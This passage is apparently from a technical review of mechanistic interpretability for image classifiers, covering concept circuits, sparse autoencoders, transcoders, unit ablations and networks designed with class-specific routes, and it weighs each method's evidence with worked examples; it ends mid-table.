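In VGG-16's graph for tow trucks, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer combine into "wheel on the road" in the ninth. The last layer has two concepts, one for tow trucks and one for surroundings such as roads, trees and people. In networks where Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 roughly a third of the way from input to output. Every network they analysed had about two concepts at the end, typically one for the object and one for its background.

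In a test on 50 classes, subtracting one concept at each of four layers reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions. This test is fairly easy to pass in a ReLU network. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the average activations of two unrelated groups of regions usually have much in common, and subtracting either average removes more than one concept. Subtracting concepts from an unrelated class would have been a stricter comparison.

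To test the links, they compared the average strength of the paths from a concept to the class with the summed class scores of the concept's regions, and found a positive correlation. Because they didn't average the scores, a concept could score higher just because it had more regions.

The graphs can also help to locate a mistake. ResNet-50 classified one picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheel and handlebars were closest to concepts from the tricycle graph, but from the second of the four layers onwards, the background and the folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. This suggests where the error arose, although Kowal and colleagues did not remove the hood to see whether the classification changed.

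Since each graph pools 50 pictures of a class, it can't show how many of them share a given path. A concept can be a node whether it appears in ten of the pictures or in all 50.

### Circuits that start from one picture

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single picture and look for several circuits in it. Each circuit begins at a root, a unit whose activation for the picture is in the top 1% of its activations across the dataset. The algorithm sets the root to zero and measures how much each unit in the next layer falls. It keeps a unit if the fall is unusually large and if the two units also pass a test of shared meaning:

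overlap = (pictures that strongly activate both units) / (pictures that strongly activate the root)

The overlap has to be above the average for the layer. The algorithm then repeats the search from each unit it has kept. For a picture of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

When Kwon and colleagues removed the circuits' units from ResNet-50, the average class score for 100 ImageNet pictures fell from 17.17 to 6.41. It fell only to 15.66 when they removed the same number of random units, and to 16.12 when they removed the same number from outside the circuits. The circuits therefore contain units that matter to the score. Some of the difference must come from the choice of roots, though, because removing a unit near its maximum takes away more activation than removing a random unit that may be silent.

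The overlap rule makes the circuits easier to read but somewhat less accurate. If zeroing one unit strongly reduces another, the second depends on the first, whether or not the same pictures activate both. Kwon and colleagues treat such links as spurious when the overlap is low. A wheel unit might respond most strongly to bicycles and wagons, and a car unit to cars, so the rule could delete the kind of link that Olah and colleagues found. The rule favours links between similar features, and the published examples do mostly follow one theme, such as blue tones that become blue scales and then decorative blue patterns. The method also discards all inhibition.

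These circuits correspond to concepts, which different classes can share. One wheel circuit occurred in pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and a circuit for a radiating pattern occurred in pictures of daisies and peacocks. When ResNet-50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the schipperke score. In a study with 33 participants, 70% judged that the method captured more meaningful and varied concepts than Kowal and colleagues' graphs.

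### A sparse autoencoder at every layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes the fullest attempt at a feature circuit for vision transformers. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the running total at every layer of three networks: DINOv2, CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions), and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet images. Each autoencoder had to leave less than 15% of the activations' squared size unexplained. An extra node in the circuit, the error term, carries whatever the features miss.

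The nodes of the graph are features, with their activations averaged over all the patches of the picture. The strength of the link from feature u to feature d in the next layer is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the typical (median) activation of u. The last factor measures how unusual u is in this picture, and the other two estimate how a change in u would affect d and then the class score. Suppose u is 3 and its median is 1. If d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 2 for each unit of d, the link has a strength of 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

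The algorithm builds the circuit backwards, starting with the k features in the last layer that contribute most to the class score. In the layer below, it adds up each feature's links to those k features only and keeps the k features with the largest totals. It repeats this step for each layer down to the first.

Earlier methods for language models ranked features by their total effect through every route, whereas this method counts only the effect that passes through the selected features. The rankings can differ when a feature works mostly through features outside the circuit. For example, suppose a fur feature has a total effect of 5, with only 1 passing through the selected features, while a whisker feature has an effect of 2 that passes entirely through them. This method would choose the whisker feature, where the earlier ones would choose fur.

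The gradients needed for these estimates are noisy in vision transformers, so the researchers adapted LibraGrad, a method that removes or rescales some of the routes by which gradients travel backwards. This correction made a larger difference than the new selection rule. In the ViT, the rule raised the faithfulness measure described below from 64.9% to 74.2%, and the correction raised it to 94.1%.

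### Three measures of a circuit

The researchers evaluated circuits for 1,500 ImageNet pictures. They removed features by setting them to their median values, and used the formula

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the class score with only circuit C intact, m(G) is the score of the full model and m(∅) is the score with every feature removed. If these are 9, 10 and 2, then f(C) is 7/8, or 87.5%. This is the circuit's faithfulness.

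Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is necessary, so it should be low. The published figure is 1 minus completeness, so higher is better. Causality measures the links between features as the average fraction by which the activations of the selected features in later layers fall when the researchers remove the selected features in one layer.

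| Circuit in the ViT | Faithfulness | Necessity (1 − completeness) | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% | not measured |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 94.2% | not measured |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

The faithfulness of feature circuits was also high in DINOv2 (85.1%) and CLIP (82.3%). Selected features scored much higher than selected neurons. This supports the use of learned features, although sparsity may account for some of the gap. Many features are close to their typical values in any one picture, so a circuit can leave them out with almost no loss of faithfulness.

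Necessity is much easier to achieve. Random features already score 78.1%, because removing any large part of the network ruins its answer. The 99.6% for selected features is therefore less impressive than it looks.

All these figures are areas under a curve, for circuits that range from no features to all of them. If straight lines join the points on a linear scale, a circuit that did nothing until it contained more than half of the features would still get a faithfulness of 25%, almost exactly the score of random neurons. Circuits with more than a tenth of the features would determine nine tenths of the result. Feature numbers run past 3,000 in some layers, so a tenth is about 300 features. The 94.1% would then mainly describe circuits with hundreds of features per layer, and be little evidence about the diagrams people read, which have three features per layer.

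Removing the selected features in one layer reduced those in later layers by about half on average, compared with about a third for random circuits, so other influences may also affect the selected features. An older method, Cross-Layer Attribution, which the researchers had to reimplement, scored slightly higher on causality (57.2%) but only 56.3% on faithfulness. It selects features for their effect on the next layers and gives less weight to their effect on the prediction. A circuit can therefore have strong links between its features and still account poorly for the prediction.

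### A green apple, layer by layer

The main example is a circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, with three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, the features are mostly for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they have become features for round fruit. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the last layer, where it dominates the prediction.

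A circuit for a tabby cat has a similar order. The lower layers contain features for fur texture and whiskers. In layer 8, features for whiskers and a cat's eye contribute strongly to a cat's face feature in layer 9, which combines with stripes and animal fur to produce a tabby feature in layer 10. The whisker features in this circuit have an estimated effect on the answer, at least for this picture, whereas the whisker feature in the earlier cat example had no effect.

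These circuits are the most readable pathways to a class so far, and they resemble the expected hierarchy. But the apple's circuit is incomplete at its most interesting step, between layers 8 and 9, where the specific Granny Smith feature appears. The researchers report that the error term seems to play a significant role there. The combination of green and round fruit is therefore only part of the explanation for the Granny Smith feature, and the rest is in activity that the autoencoder could not express as features.

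Many of the strongest links also join features with nearly the same direction in successive layers. This happens when a feature such as green stays in the ViT's residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs. Those parts of the diagram therefore show the network storing green rather than building anything from it. The network does also form new combinations. For instance, two features in layer 3 matched one feature in layer 4 better together (a cosine similarity of 0.62) than separately (0.44 and 0.48).

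The evidence for composition is clearest in simple shapes. The researchers replaced the class score m with the activation of a single layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Its circuit started with colour contrasts, which formed a line detector, and lines then combined into curves. Earlier researchers had found similar circuits in InceptionV1, so this result partly supports Olah and colleagues' claim that different networks form similar circuits.

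### Agreement grows towards the output

To compare circuits within a class, the researchers selected 100 features per layer for each picture and calculated the Dice overlap between pairs of pictures. They then subtracted the overlap expected from random selections, which would be only about 0.03 for 100 features out of about 3,000. In all three networks, the adjusted overlap rose in the later layers for pictures of the same class but stayed low for pictures of different classes.

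As with Wang and colleagues' gates, some of the agreement in late layers comes from the method, because the searches for two pictures of apples start from the same class score. The low agreement in early layers is more convincing, because the searches select different features there despite this shared starting point. Like the late clusters in ResNet-152, this suggests that the routes for pictures of one class overlap mainly in the late layers.

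The researchers caution that averaging the circuits of all the pictures in a class may not produce anything meaningful, since the network may use different pathways for different pictures of the same class. The Granny Smith diagram shows how the network processed one apple, and a red-lit or half-eaten one might need another diagram.

### Graffiti on freight cars

A circuit can be useful for more than one picture even if the pictures don't share the whole route. The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes that other work had linked to misleading features. For each class, they drew a circuit for one picture and picked out the misleading feature by hand. The circuit for a freight car combined features for containers, wheels and graffiti in layer 9. It included graffiti because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. Other misleading features were bird feeders for hummingbirds,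 eucalyptus for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

Removing the one misleading feature in each of the seven classes raised the average chance that the network scored a real member of the class above a picture that showed only that feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training pictures of each class reached 0.917.

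The researchers found each feature in one picture, and removing it changed the scores of many other pictures in the expected direction. This is strong evidence that the circuits identify features the network uses. It is weaker evidence about how often the method would find an unknown problem, because the researchers already knew which classes to examine.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848, but the loss could be larger in the seven classes concerned. These seven of the 1,000 classes make up only 350 of the 50,000 standard test pictures, and a drop of 0.001 corresponds to about 50 pictures. If all of these were in the seven classes, one in seven of their pictures would have become an error.

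### Transcoders and routes to abstract concepts

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder imitates that computation. It receives the same input as an MLP block, one of the small two-layer networks in a transformer, and learns to predict the block's output from a few active features. Researchers can then follow links between features without going through the block's polysemantic units.

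In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO recognise concepts that have no fixed appearance, such as "angry". They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and traced a separate circuit for each icon in a test set. To measure each feature's importance, they gave the final score a credit of 1 and passed it backwards, dividing it among features in proportion to the strength of their links. Two features with links of strength 3 and 1 to the same later feature receive three quarters and one quarter of its credit.

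Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers. Features for objects, such as fire or a face, came before the abstract concept, and interventions showed that these intermediate features affected its recognition. For icons that contained the written word, the route ran from simple shapes to text instead, so one concept can have at least two routes.

The labels in these circuits fit the icons partly by design. Ding and colleagues correlated each feature with words that a language model had assigned to the icons, then removed any word that did not apply to the icon being explained. A feature for both red things and circles is labelled only "red" when the icon has no circle. This makes a circuit easier to read, but it hides that the same feature would mean something else in another icon. Each transcoder also keeps 1,024 features active at a time, so a short labelled path shows only a small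 part of the computation.

### Replacing the blocks across layers

A cross-layer transcoder lets features in one layer help to predict the outputs of all later blocks. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them for two versions of CLIP. The predicted output of block j is

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁→ⱼ + z₂W₂→ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼ→ⱼ

where zᵢ contains the active features of layer i, and Wᵢ→ⱼ is a learned table of weights from layer i to block j. Each term is one layer's contribution. The transcoder replaces only the MLP blocks, and the network's own attention steps stay in place.

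They measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes to see how much the replacements preserve. The table shows the results for the version of CLIP with larger patches, using 128 active features per layer.

| Blocks replaced | Class token only | Class token and patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

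The replacement works well in the last few layers. When it covers all the layers and patches, errors build up because each replaced block receives inputs that earlier replacements have altered. The version with smaller patches lost less, falling from 84.3% to 80.9%.

The results for the class token alone are less impressive than they seem, because the original blocks still processed all 49 patches and the class token could collect their output through the original attention steps. The model may recognise edges, textures and parts mostly in the patches, in which case these tests leave most of the original computation in place.

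Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the contributions to trace where the final representation comes from. For patches, each block's output came mostly from features in its own layer, while for the class token it came from features in many layers. In a test on the last block, removing the layer with the largest contribution reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest contributions preserved it. The contributions therefore identify what matters in the transcoder's version of the block, but the test doesn't show whether the original block gets its result in the same way.

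*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that a circuit of learned features may not match the steps the network takes. Suppose a network first detects a wheel from edges and then detects a car from the wheel. A cross-layer transcoder can predict the outputs of both steps directly from the edge features. Every output would be right, but the circuit would lack the link from wheel to car. The main evidence is a small network that computes a logical formula in known steps. The transcoder replaced this chain of steps with a sum of direct ones.

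The usual penalty on active features can encourage a model to use one early feature in place of several later ones. In one of Chatzoudis and colleagues' versions, the penalty for a feature is tanh(c‖W‖|z|), averaged over features, where z is its activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its output weights taken together. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 each. The combined length is √4 = 2, so if c|z| is 1, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05.

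The version in the accuracy table has no such penalty because it allows 128 features in every layer, but nothing in its training rewards keeping intermediate steps. The spread of credit for the class token could reflect how CLIP works or be a shortcut of this kind. The local pattern for patches suggests that the transcoder does not take shortcuts everywhere. The evidence of unfaithful circuits in larger networks is preliminary and comes from language models, where transcoders with and without cross-layer links sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

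### Where features are and how they get there

The residual replacement model and Ding and colleagues' circuits average each feature's activation over the picture's patches, which keeps the graphs small but discards position. In a ViT that divides a picture into 196 patches, a feature has the same average whether its activation is 19.6 in one patch and zero elsewhere, or 0.1 in every patch. More importantly, a picture with wheels below windows can have the same averages as one with wheels above them. The car unit in InceptionV1 distinguishes these arrangements, but an averaged circuit would show only that both wheels and windows contributed.

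The networks themselves do represent position. The researchers who developed the residual replacement model found features in the ViT that respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and traced how some of them contribute to a feature for the left side of an object. They averaged over patches because they expected neighbouring patches to contain much the same features, but acknowledge that some interactions between patches may be important, especially those with the class token.

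Those interactions happen through attention. In a ViT classifier, an ear feature in one patch can affect the answer only if attention carries information from that patch to the class token, directly or through other patches. The residual replacement model's links include some of this effect because the gradients pass through the attention steps, but the links don't show which patch supplied the information or why attention selected it. A diagram can therefore link "cat's eye" to "cat's face" without explaining how the network combined an eye and whiskers from different patches.

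In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) handle attention differently in Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about pictures. They keep separate nodes for different positions and hold the attention pattern fixed at its values for one input. Their graphs can show what information attention carried between positions, but not what caused the attention pattern. Their transcoders are also in the part of the model that produces language, which receives the picture as 256 vectors from a separate image encoder. Most of the visual recognition may therefore happen in the encoder, outside the graph.

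Żukowska and colleagues include attention directly in their class circuits. The nodes are whole attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) and whole MLP blocks, and the links show which nodes pass information to which. They also found circuits through which text pasted on a picture misleads CLIP, and weakening the text's effect within those circuits made CLIP more resistant to it. This is causal evidence about the routes information takes, but a node such as "head 5 in layer 8" has no readable meaning, so the circuits don't identify the features being passed along. The Granny Smith circuit does name its features, but it omits most of the routes information takes.

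## Controlled experiments: removing, planting and building in pathways

The network behind the Granny Smith circuit came from ordinary training, so researchers can check the circuit against the network's answers but have no known correct pathway to compare it with. The evidence is firmer when a researcher changes something inside the network, as in the removal of the graffiti feature, or knows the right answer because someone planted it, as with the coloured patches on cats and dogs. Experiments of both kinds have tested whether classes depend on particular units, and some researchers have built networks in which every class has its own route.

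### Units that prefer one class

The simplest class pathway would consist of units that respond mainly to that class. Researchers disagreed in 2018 about whether such units matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. With many classes, a high score doesn't mean that the unit has a single favourite. A unit that responds equally to 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and to no others would still score 0.82.

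Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may have strengthened the correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while removing units did more damage in earlier layers. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

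In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did similar ablations but measured the effect on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorted photographs of places into 365 classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

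The two findings are consistent because every class had the same number of test pictures, which makes overall accuracy the average of the class accuracies. A fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers that average by only 0.06 points. The overall fall of 0.2 points corresponds to a total of about 73 points across all classes, of which youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38. Overall accuracy can therefore make a unit that matters a lot for two classes look less important than an edge detector that matters a little for every class.

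Many other units mattered to particular classes, as the bed unit did. Removing a unit for waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy on some class by over 10 points. These figures are somewhat inflated, since each is the largest drop among 365 classes and accuracy on some classes would fall by chance. As a check, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of all the layer's units. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit classes than removing random directions did, so some of the damage is specific to the units.

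Classes also depended on small groups of units. Average accuracy was about 51% with all units in place. Removing the five units whose loss hurt a class most lowered its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

These results support the idea that a class depends on particular units, but not that each class has its own separate pathway. A unit that responded to signs on a white background mattered most for recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Recorded activations also don't reliably show which class depends most on a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, given the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on. That is far better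 than guessing among 365 classes, but a pathway built from these predictions would assign most units to the wrong class.

The training method also affects how much a single unit matters. Zhou and colleagues trained another network with a random half of the channels in its last convolutional layer switched off at each step. Its accuracy was only 2 points lower, but removing any one of those channels did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The information about each class was evidently spread over more units.

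### Training for and against selectivity

The effect of removing a unit from a trained network may not show whether the network needs that unit or the feature it carries. If three units carry the same feature, removing one may change nothing even though the feature is essential. A network may also recover from the loss of a unit if it is trained further. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), one more pass through the training data restored most of the accuracy lost to ablation.

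Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They trained convolutional networks to reduce

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

where the average covers all the convolutional layers. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The output layer is exempt, because it has to be selective to give an answer.

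A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, about a third of the normal level, the network was as accurate as the normally trained one. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it was reduced by a factor of 20.

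Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried, and was down to about 25% with α at 5. They ruled out that the units had become selective by staying silent for nearly all pictures, because most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs at a setting where accuracy had already fallen.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to directions, which are combinations of many units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective directions. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of these directions also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply moved there from single units. In the last two, it was much the same at every penalty. A pathway made of class-specific directions could therefore survive in those two layers,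 and several kinds of evidence suggest that pictures of one class have most in common there.

The experiment is strong evidence that convolutional networks don't need class-selective units to classify pictures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. But a pathway doesn't have to consist of class-selective units. A wheel detector that responds to cars, trucks and bicycles has fairly low selectivity for any one class, yet it could be an essential part of the pathway for all three. The measure also uses each unit's average over the whole picture, so it would miss a unit that has the same average for every class but helps to distinguish them by where in the picture it fires.

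It is less clear why ordinary training produces more selectivity than the finished network needs. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data). If so, some selective units in a trained network may be left over from that stage, which would be another reason not to infer a unit's role from its response alone.

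### Codes in a task with known features

An artificial task, unlike a set of photographs, can come with a list of the features that a network ought to find. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied tasks made of logical rules in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. A single unit can compute "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1 as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Several units can also compute the same AND, while each of them takes part in other ANDs. The set of units that computes one AND is called its code.

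One of their networks, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, learned to output yes when both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were on. The inputs x₃ and x₁₁ formed one pair, and both had positive weights into the same six hidden units. Together these six units identified the pair, though no single unit did. One of the six also responded to three other pairs, so it was polysemantic, even though 16 units were enough to give each pair its own.

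Adler and colleagues could recover the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. Given enough training data, this almost always reproduced the whole rule. But the procedure assumed that the rule consisted of pairs, which someone studying an unfamiliar network wouldn't know.

A harder task resembled a very simple kind of vision. The network had to classify rows of 128 zeros and ones by whether they contained four consecutive ones. Apart from an occasional row of all zeros, every row had six ones, all within a stretch of eight positions, so the network couldn't succeed by counting them. With one layer of 128 hidden units, it reached 99% accuracy on new rows.

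For each possible starting position, Adler and colleagues defined the code as all the hidden units with positive weights on the four inputs of the run and a positive weight in the final answer. A code had about 13 units on average, and two codes shared an average of 2.35. Each of these units added a negative constant to its sum, which works against firing unless enough of the ones are present, much as in an AND.

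To find the runs in a new row, they passed the row through the first layer and compared the resulting activations with the codes. They counted a run as present if every unit in its code was about as active as that run should make it, allowing for some interference from other runs. The codes come entirely from the weights, but finding a run with them also requires recorded activations.

Across 50 trained networks, the codes gave exactly the right set of runs for 82.63% of test rows. About half of the rows contained no run. These were easier, with false alarms on only 6.8% of them, so the codes must have been exactly right for about 72% of the rows that did contain a run. When used only to detect whether a row contained any run, the codes missed 7.7% of the rows that did, compared with 1.7% for the network itself.

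A published sample of 40 rows contains seven mistakes. In three of them, the codes found only some of several overlapping runs. For example, five consecutive ones contain two runs of four, and the codes sometimes detected only one. In two other rows the codes missed the only run, in another they reported a run that wasn't there, and in the last they placed the run one position too early.

The network was trained only to answer yes or no, so it is impressive that its hidden layer also shows where the run is. The codes leave out every hidden unit with a negative weight in the final answer. Those units tended to have weights of alternating sign, so they responded to a one without its neighbour and counted as evidence against a run. Leaving them out probably explains part of the gap between the codes and the network. The test also reads the codes without removing them, so it is closer to a probe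 than to an ablation.

The result does show that a feature can have a definite, recoverable place in the weights even when no single unit represents it. Adler and colleagues could find that place because they knew that a run meant four neighbouring inputs. Researchers lack this knowledge for a wheel in a photograph, which has no fixed set of pixels, and for the later layers of a deep network, which have no list of known inputs.

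### Giving every class a route

Some researchers design networks to contain class pathways from the start. In *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, Avranas and Kountouris (2022) modified ResNeXt, a convolutional network whose blocks each contain several parallel branches. A block adds the outputs of its branches to its input and passes on the sum. Before training, Avranas and Kountouris gave each class a codeword for each of the later blocks. The codeword is a string of ones and zeros that specifies which branches should be active for that class. In the last blocks of the CIFAR-10 network, each class had three of the ten branches.

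During training, each of these blocks adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

penalty = (1/N) Σₙ (r·Eₙ − wₙ)⁴

Here N is the number of branches, wₙ is the class's digit for branch n, and r is the share of branches assigned to the class. Eₙ is the strength of branch n's output, which is its average square, rescaled so that the strengths add up to N. If a class is assigned three of ten branches, the penalty is zero when each of the three has a strength of 10/3 and the others are silent, because 0.3 × 10/3 = 1.

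Avranas and Kountouris removed branches from the network and showed that the routes contribute to classification. Accuracy fell as they removed more of the branches assigned to a picture's class, while removing unassigned branches left it unchanged or raised it slightly. This increase can't be used to improve the classifier, because choosing which branches to remove requires already knowing the class. Removing all the assigned branches from one block didn't always lead to a wrong answer, probably because information could still pass through the block's shortcut.

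They also kept only the branches assigned to one class throughout the network, and used what was left as a detector for that class. The CIFAR-10 detectors had 38% of the original parameters. On average, 93% of the pictures they accepted belonged to the class, and they accepted 77% of the pictures in that class. The sub-networks in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* accepted 98.6% of the pictures in their class, but only about half of the pictures they accepted belonged to it. A designed route can evidently be much more exclusive than one found afterwards, although part of the difference comes from where each method sets its threshold.

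Comparing the branches' strengths at any of these blocks with all the codewords, and choosing the nearest class, gives a prediction from the route alone. In the CIFAR-10 network, which has six such blocks, the final answer was right 98.1% of the time when all six predictions agreed with it, but only 52.0% of the time when none did. So in this network, an input that follows its class's route is much more likely to get the correct label.

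The route is still not interpretable. Avranas and Kountouris assigned branches to classes without regard to meaning, so cats and trucks may share a branch, and a class's codeword doesn't show what its branches detect.

In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead let the network learn which filters belong to which class. They group the filters of only one late convolutional layer, usually the last. A table gives the probability that each filter belongs to each class. For every training picture, the algorithm uses these probabilities to draw a set of filters for one class, sets the other filters to zero and runs the final classifier a second time. The network learns to classify the picture correctly both with all its filters and with only the drawn set.

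Removing a class's filters from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 33.3%, so those filters were largely necessary. The effect was smaller with six classes of animals, where the same removal lowered a ResNet-18 only from 80.0% to 63.9% and an EfficientNet from 94.0% to 87.3%. Those networks could still recognise most of the animals with their remaining filters.

The evidence for readability consists of heat maps for selected pictures. Filters for a class tended to highlight the animal, such as a cat's body or a horse's head, while the other filters mostly highlighted things like meadow and road. The maps help a person see which part of the picture a group of filters responds to. But the group's only label is the name of the class, so the explanation for a cat is that the cat filters fired, with no mention of fur or ears.

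### Information in what is switched off

Designers of such networks have to prevent the choice of pathway from revealing the correct label. An early version of PICNN selected filters by the picture's correct label. The network quickly reduced the second loss to zero, because the set of active filters was enough to identify the label. Guo and colleagues fixed this by selecting filters according to the network's own prediction.

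That removes the correct label, but the choice of filters still passes the network's own prediction to the final classifier. With only the predicted class's filters active, the CIFAR-10 network was right 94.8% of the time, almost as often as with all of them. Filters that always produced the answer "cat" when selected would achieve this too. The fall to 33.3% after removal is therefore better evidence that the groups matter.

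Avranas and Kountouris found a similar leak. When they placed the branch outputs side by side instead of adding them, the single-class detectors became very poor, and fewer than 20% of the pictures they accepted belonged to the class. They attribute this to later blocks being able to detect which branches were silent and use that information. Adding the outputs hides which branch contributed what. A pathway that lists only active features would miss such signals, just as it would miss the silent wheel detector that helps to rule out a truck.

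The problem is harder to avoid in gated networks, which select features separately for each input. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of these networks called InterpretCC. One network, the gate, processes all the input features and selects which ones to keep. A second network makes the prediction from those alone. In another version, people or a language model first sort the features into named groups, and the gate selects which groups to use.

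The models work on text, tables and records over time, not pictures, and they select input features rather than features inside the network. They were at least comparable in accuracy to ordinary networks in nearly all the tests. The clearest failure was on a breast cancer dataset, where selecting single features gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an ordinary network. Selecting groups of features gave 94.9%, so the loss depended on how the features were divided.

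The explanations are short. In a task of predicting whether students would pass an online course, the gate kept about 10% of the 45 features. Fifty-six teachers rated how useful and trustworthy the explanations seemed for four students. This version averaged 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.20 and 3.38 for two other kinds of interpretable network. These ratings don't establish that the teachers understood the model.

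In one example from Swamy and colleagues, the model selects a student's regularity and video watching, and they state that it used no other aspects for the prediction. This is true only of the second network, because the gate takes all 45 features as input. Suppose the gate kept "video watching" for students it predicted would pass and "forum visits" for those it predicted would fail. The second network could then ignore the values of both features and predict the outcome from which one was present. The explanation would name one sensible feature, even though the decision had used all 45. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is a black box, but they consider the reasons for its selection less useful to people than the selection itself.

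### Three features for a bird

The most readable of these designs gives each class a few features that other classes can share. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary trained network such as ResNet-50. An optimisation procedure selects a small set of the network's final features, usually 50, and assigns the same number to each class, usually five. Training then continues with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to their new role. The score of a class is the sum of its features' activations, which a ReLU keeps from being negative.

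The main example uses an even smaller version, with 30 features in total and three for each bird species. The shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird share two features and differ in the third, which for the bronzed cowbird is a red eye. In one picture of a bronzed cowbird, the eye is pale and hard to see, so the red-eye feature hardly activates. The model outputs a group of black birds that share the two clearly visible features, because the evidence is too weak to distinguish them.

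These groups are statistically guaranteed to include the correct species at a chosen rate. The method uses a separate set of labelled pictures to decide how large the groups must be to meet that rate. At a target of 88%, a group contained 1.22 species on average, about as few as with a standard method that ignores the features. At 95%, it contained 9.05, compared with 2.41 for the standard method. Keeping the groups consistent with the named features therefore makes them much larger when the user wants to be nearly certain.

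The explanation is exactly faithful for the last step, because the class score is the sum of the listed features, with no hidden contributions to estimate. The explanation doesn't describe the many ResNet-50 layers that produce those features. A feature called "red eye" might also respond to something that usually accompanies red eyes, and readers can't detect this from the formula for the score.

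Norrenbrock and colleagues judged readability with automatic measures and examples. One measure compares how similar species are in the model with how similar they are in attributes labelled by people, such as wing colour. It rose from 34.0 in the original network to 75.0. An extra term in the training loss raised another measure, which compares single features with labelled attributes, from 3.0 to 3.8. These results suggest that the features are closer to human descriptions, but agreement with labels doesn't guarantee that a person would correctly guess what a feature detects.

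### What the routes cost and what they prove

Built-in routes need not make a network less accurate. The table compares each design with an ordinary network of the same type.

| Design | Pictures | Ordinary network | With routes |
|---|---|---|---|
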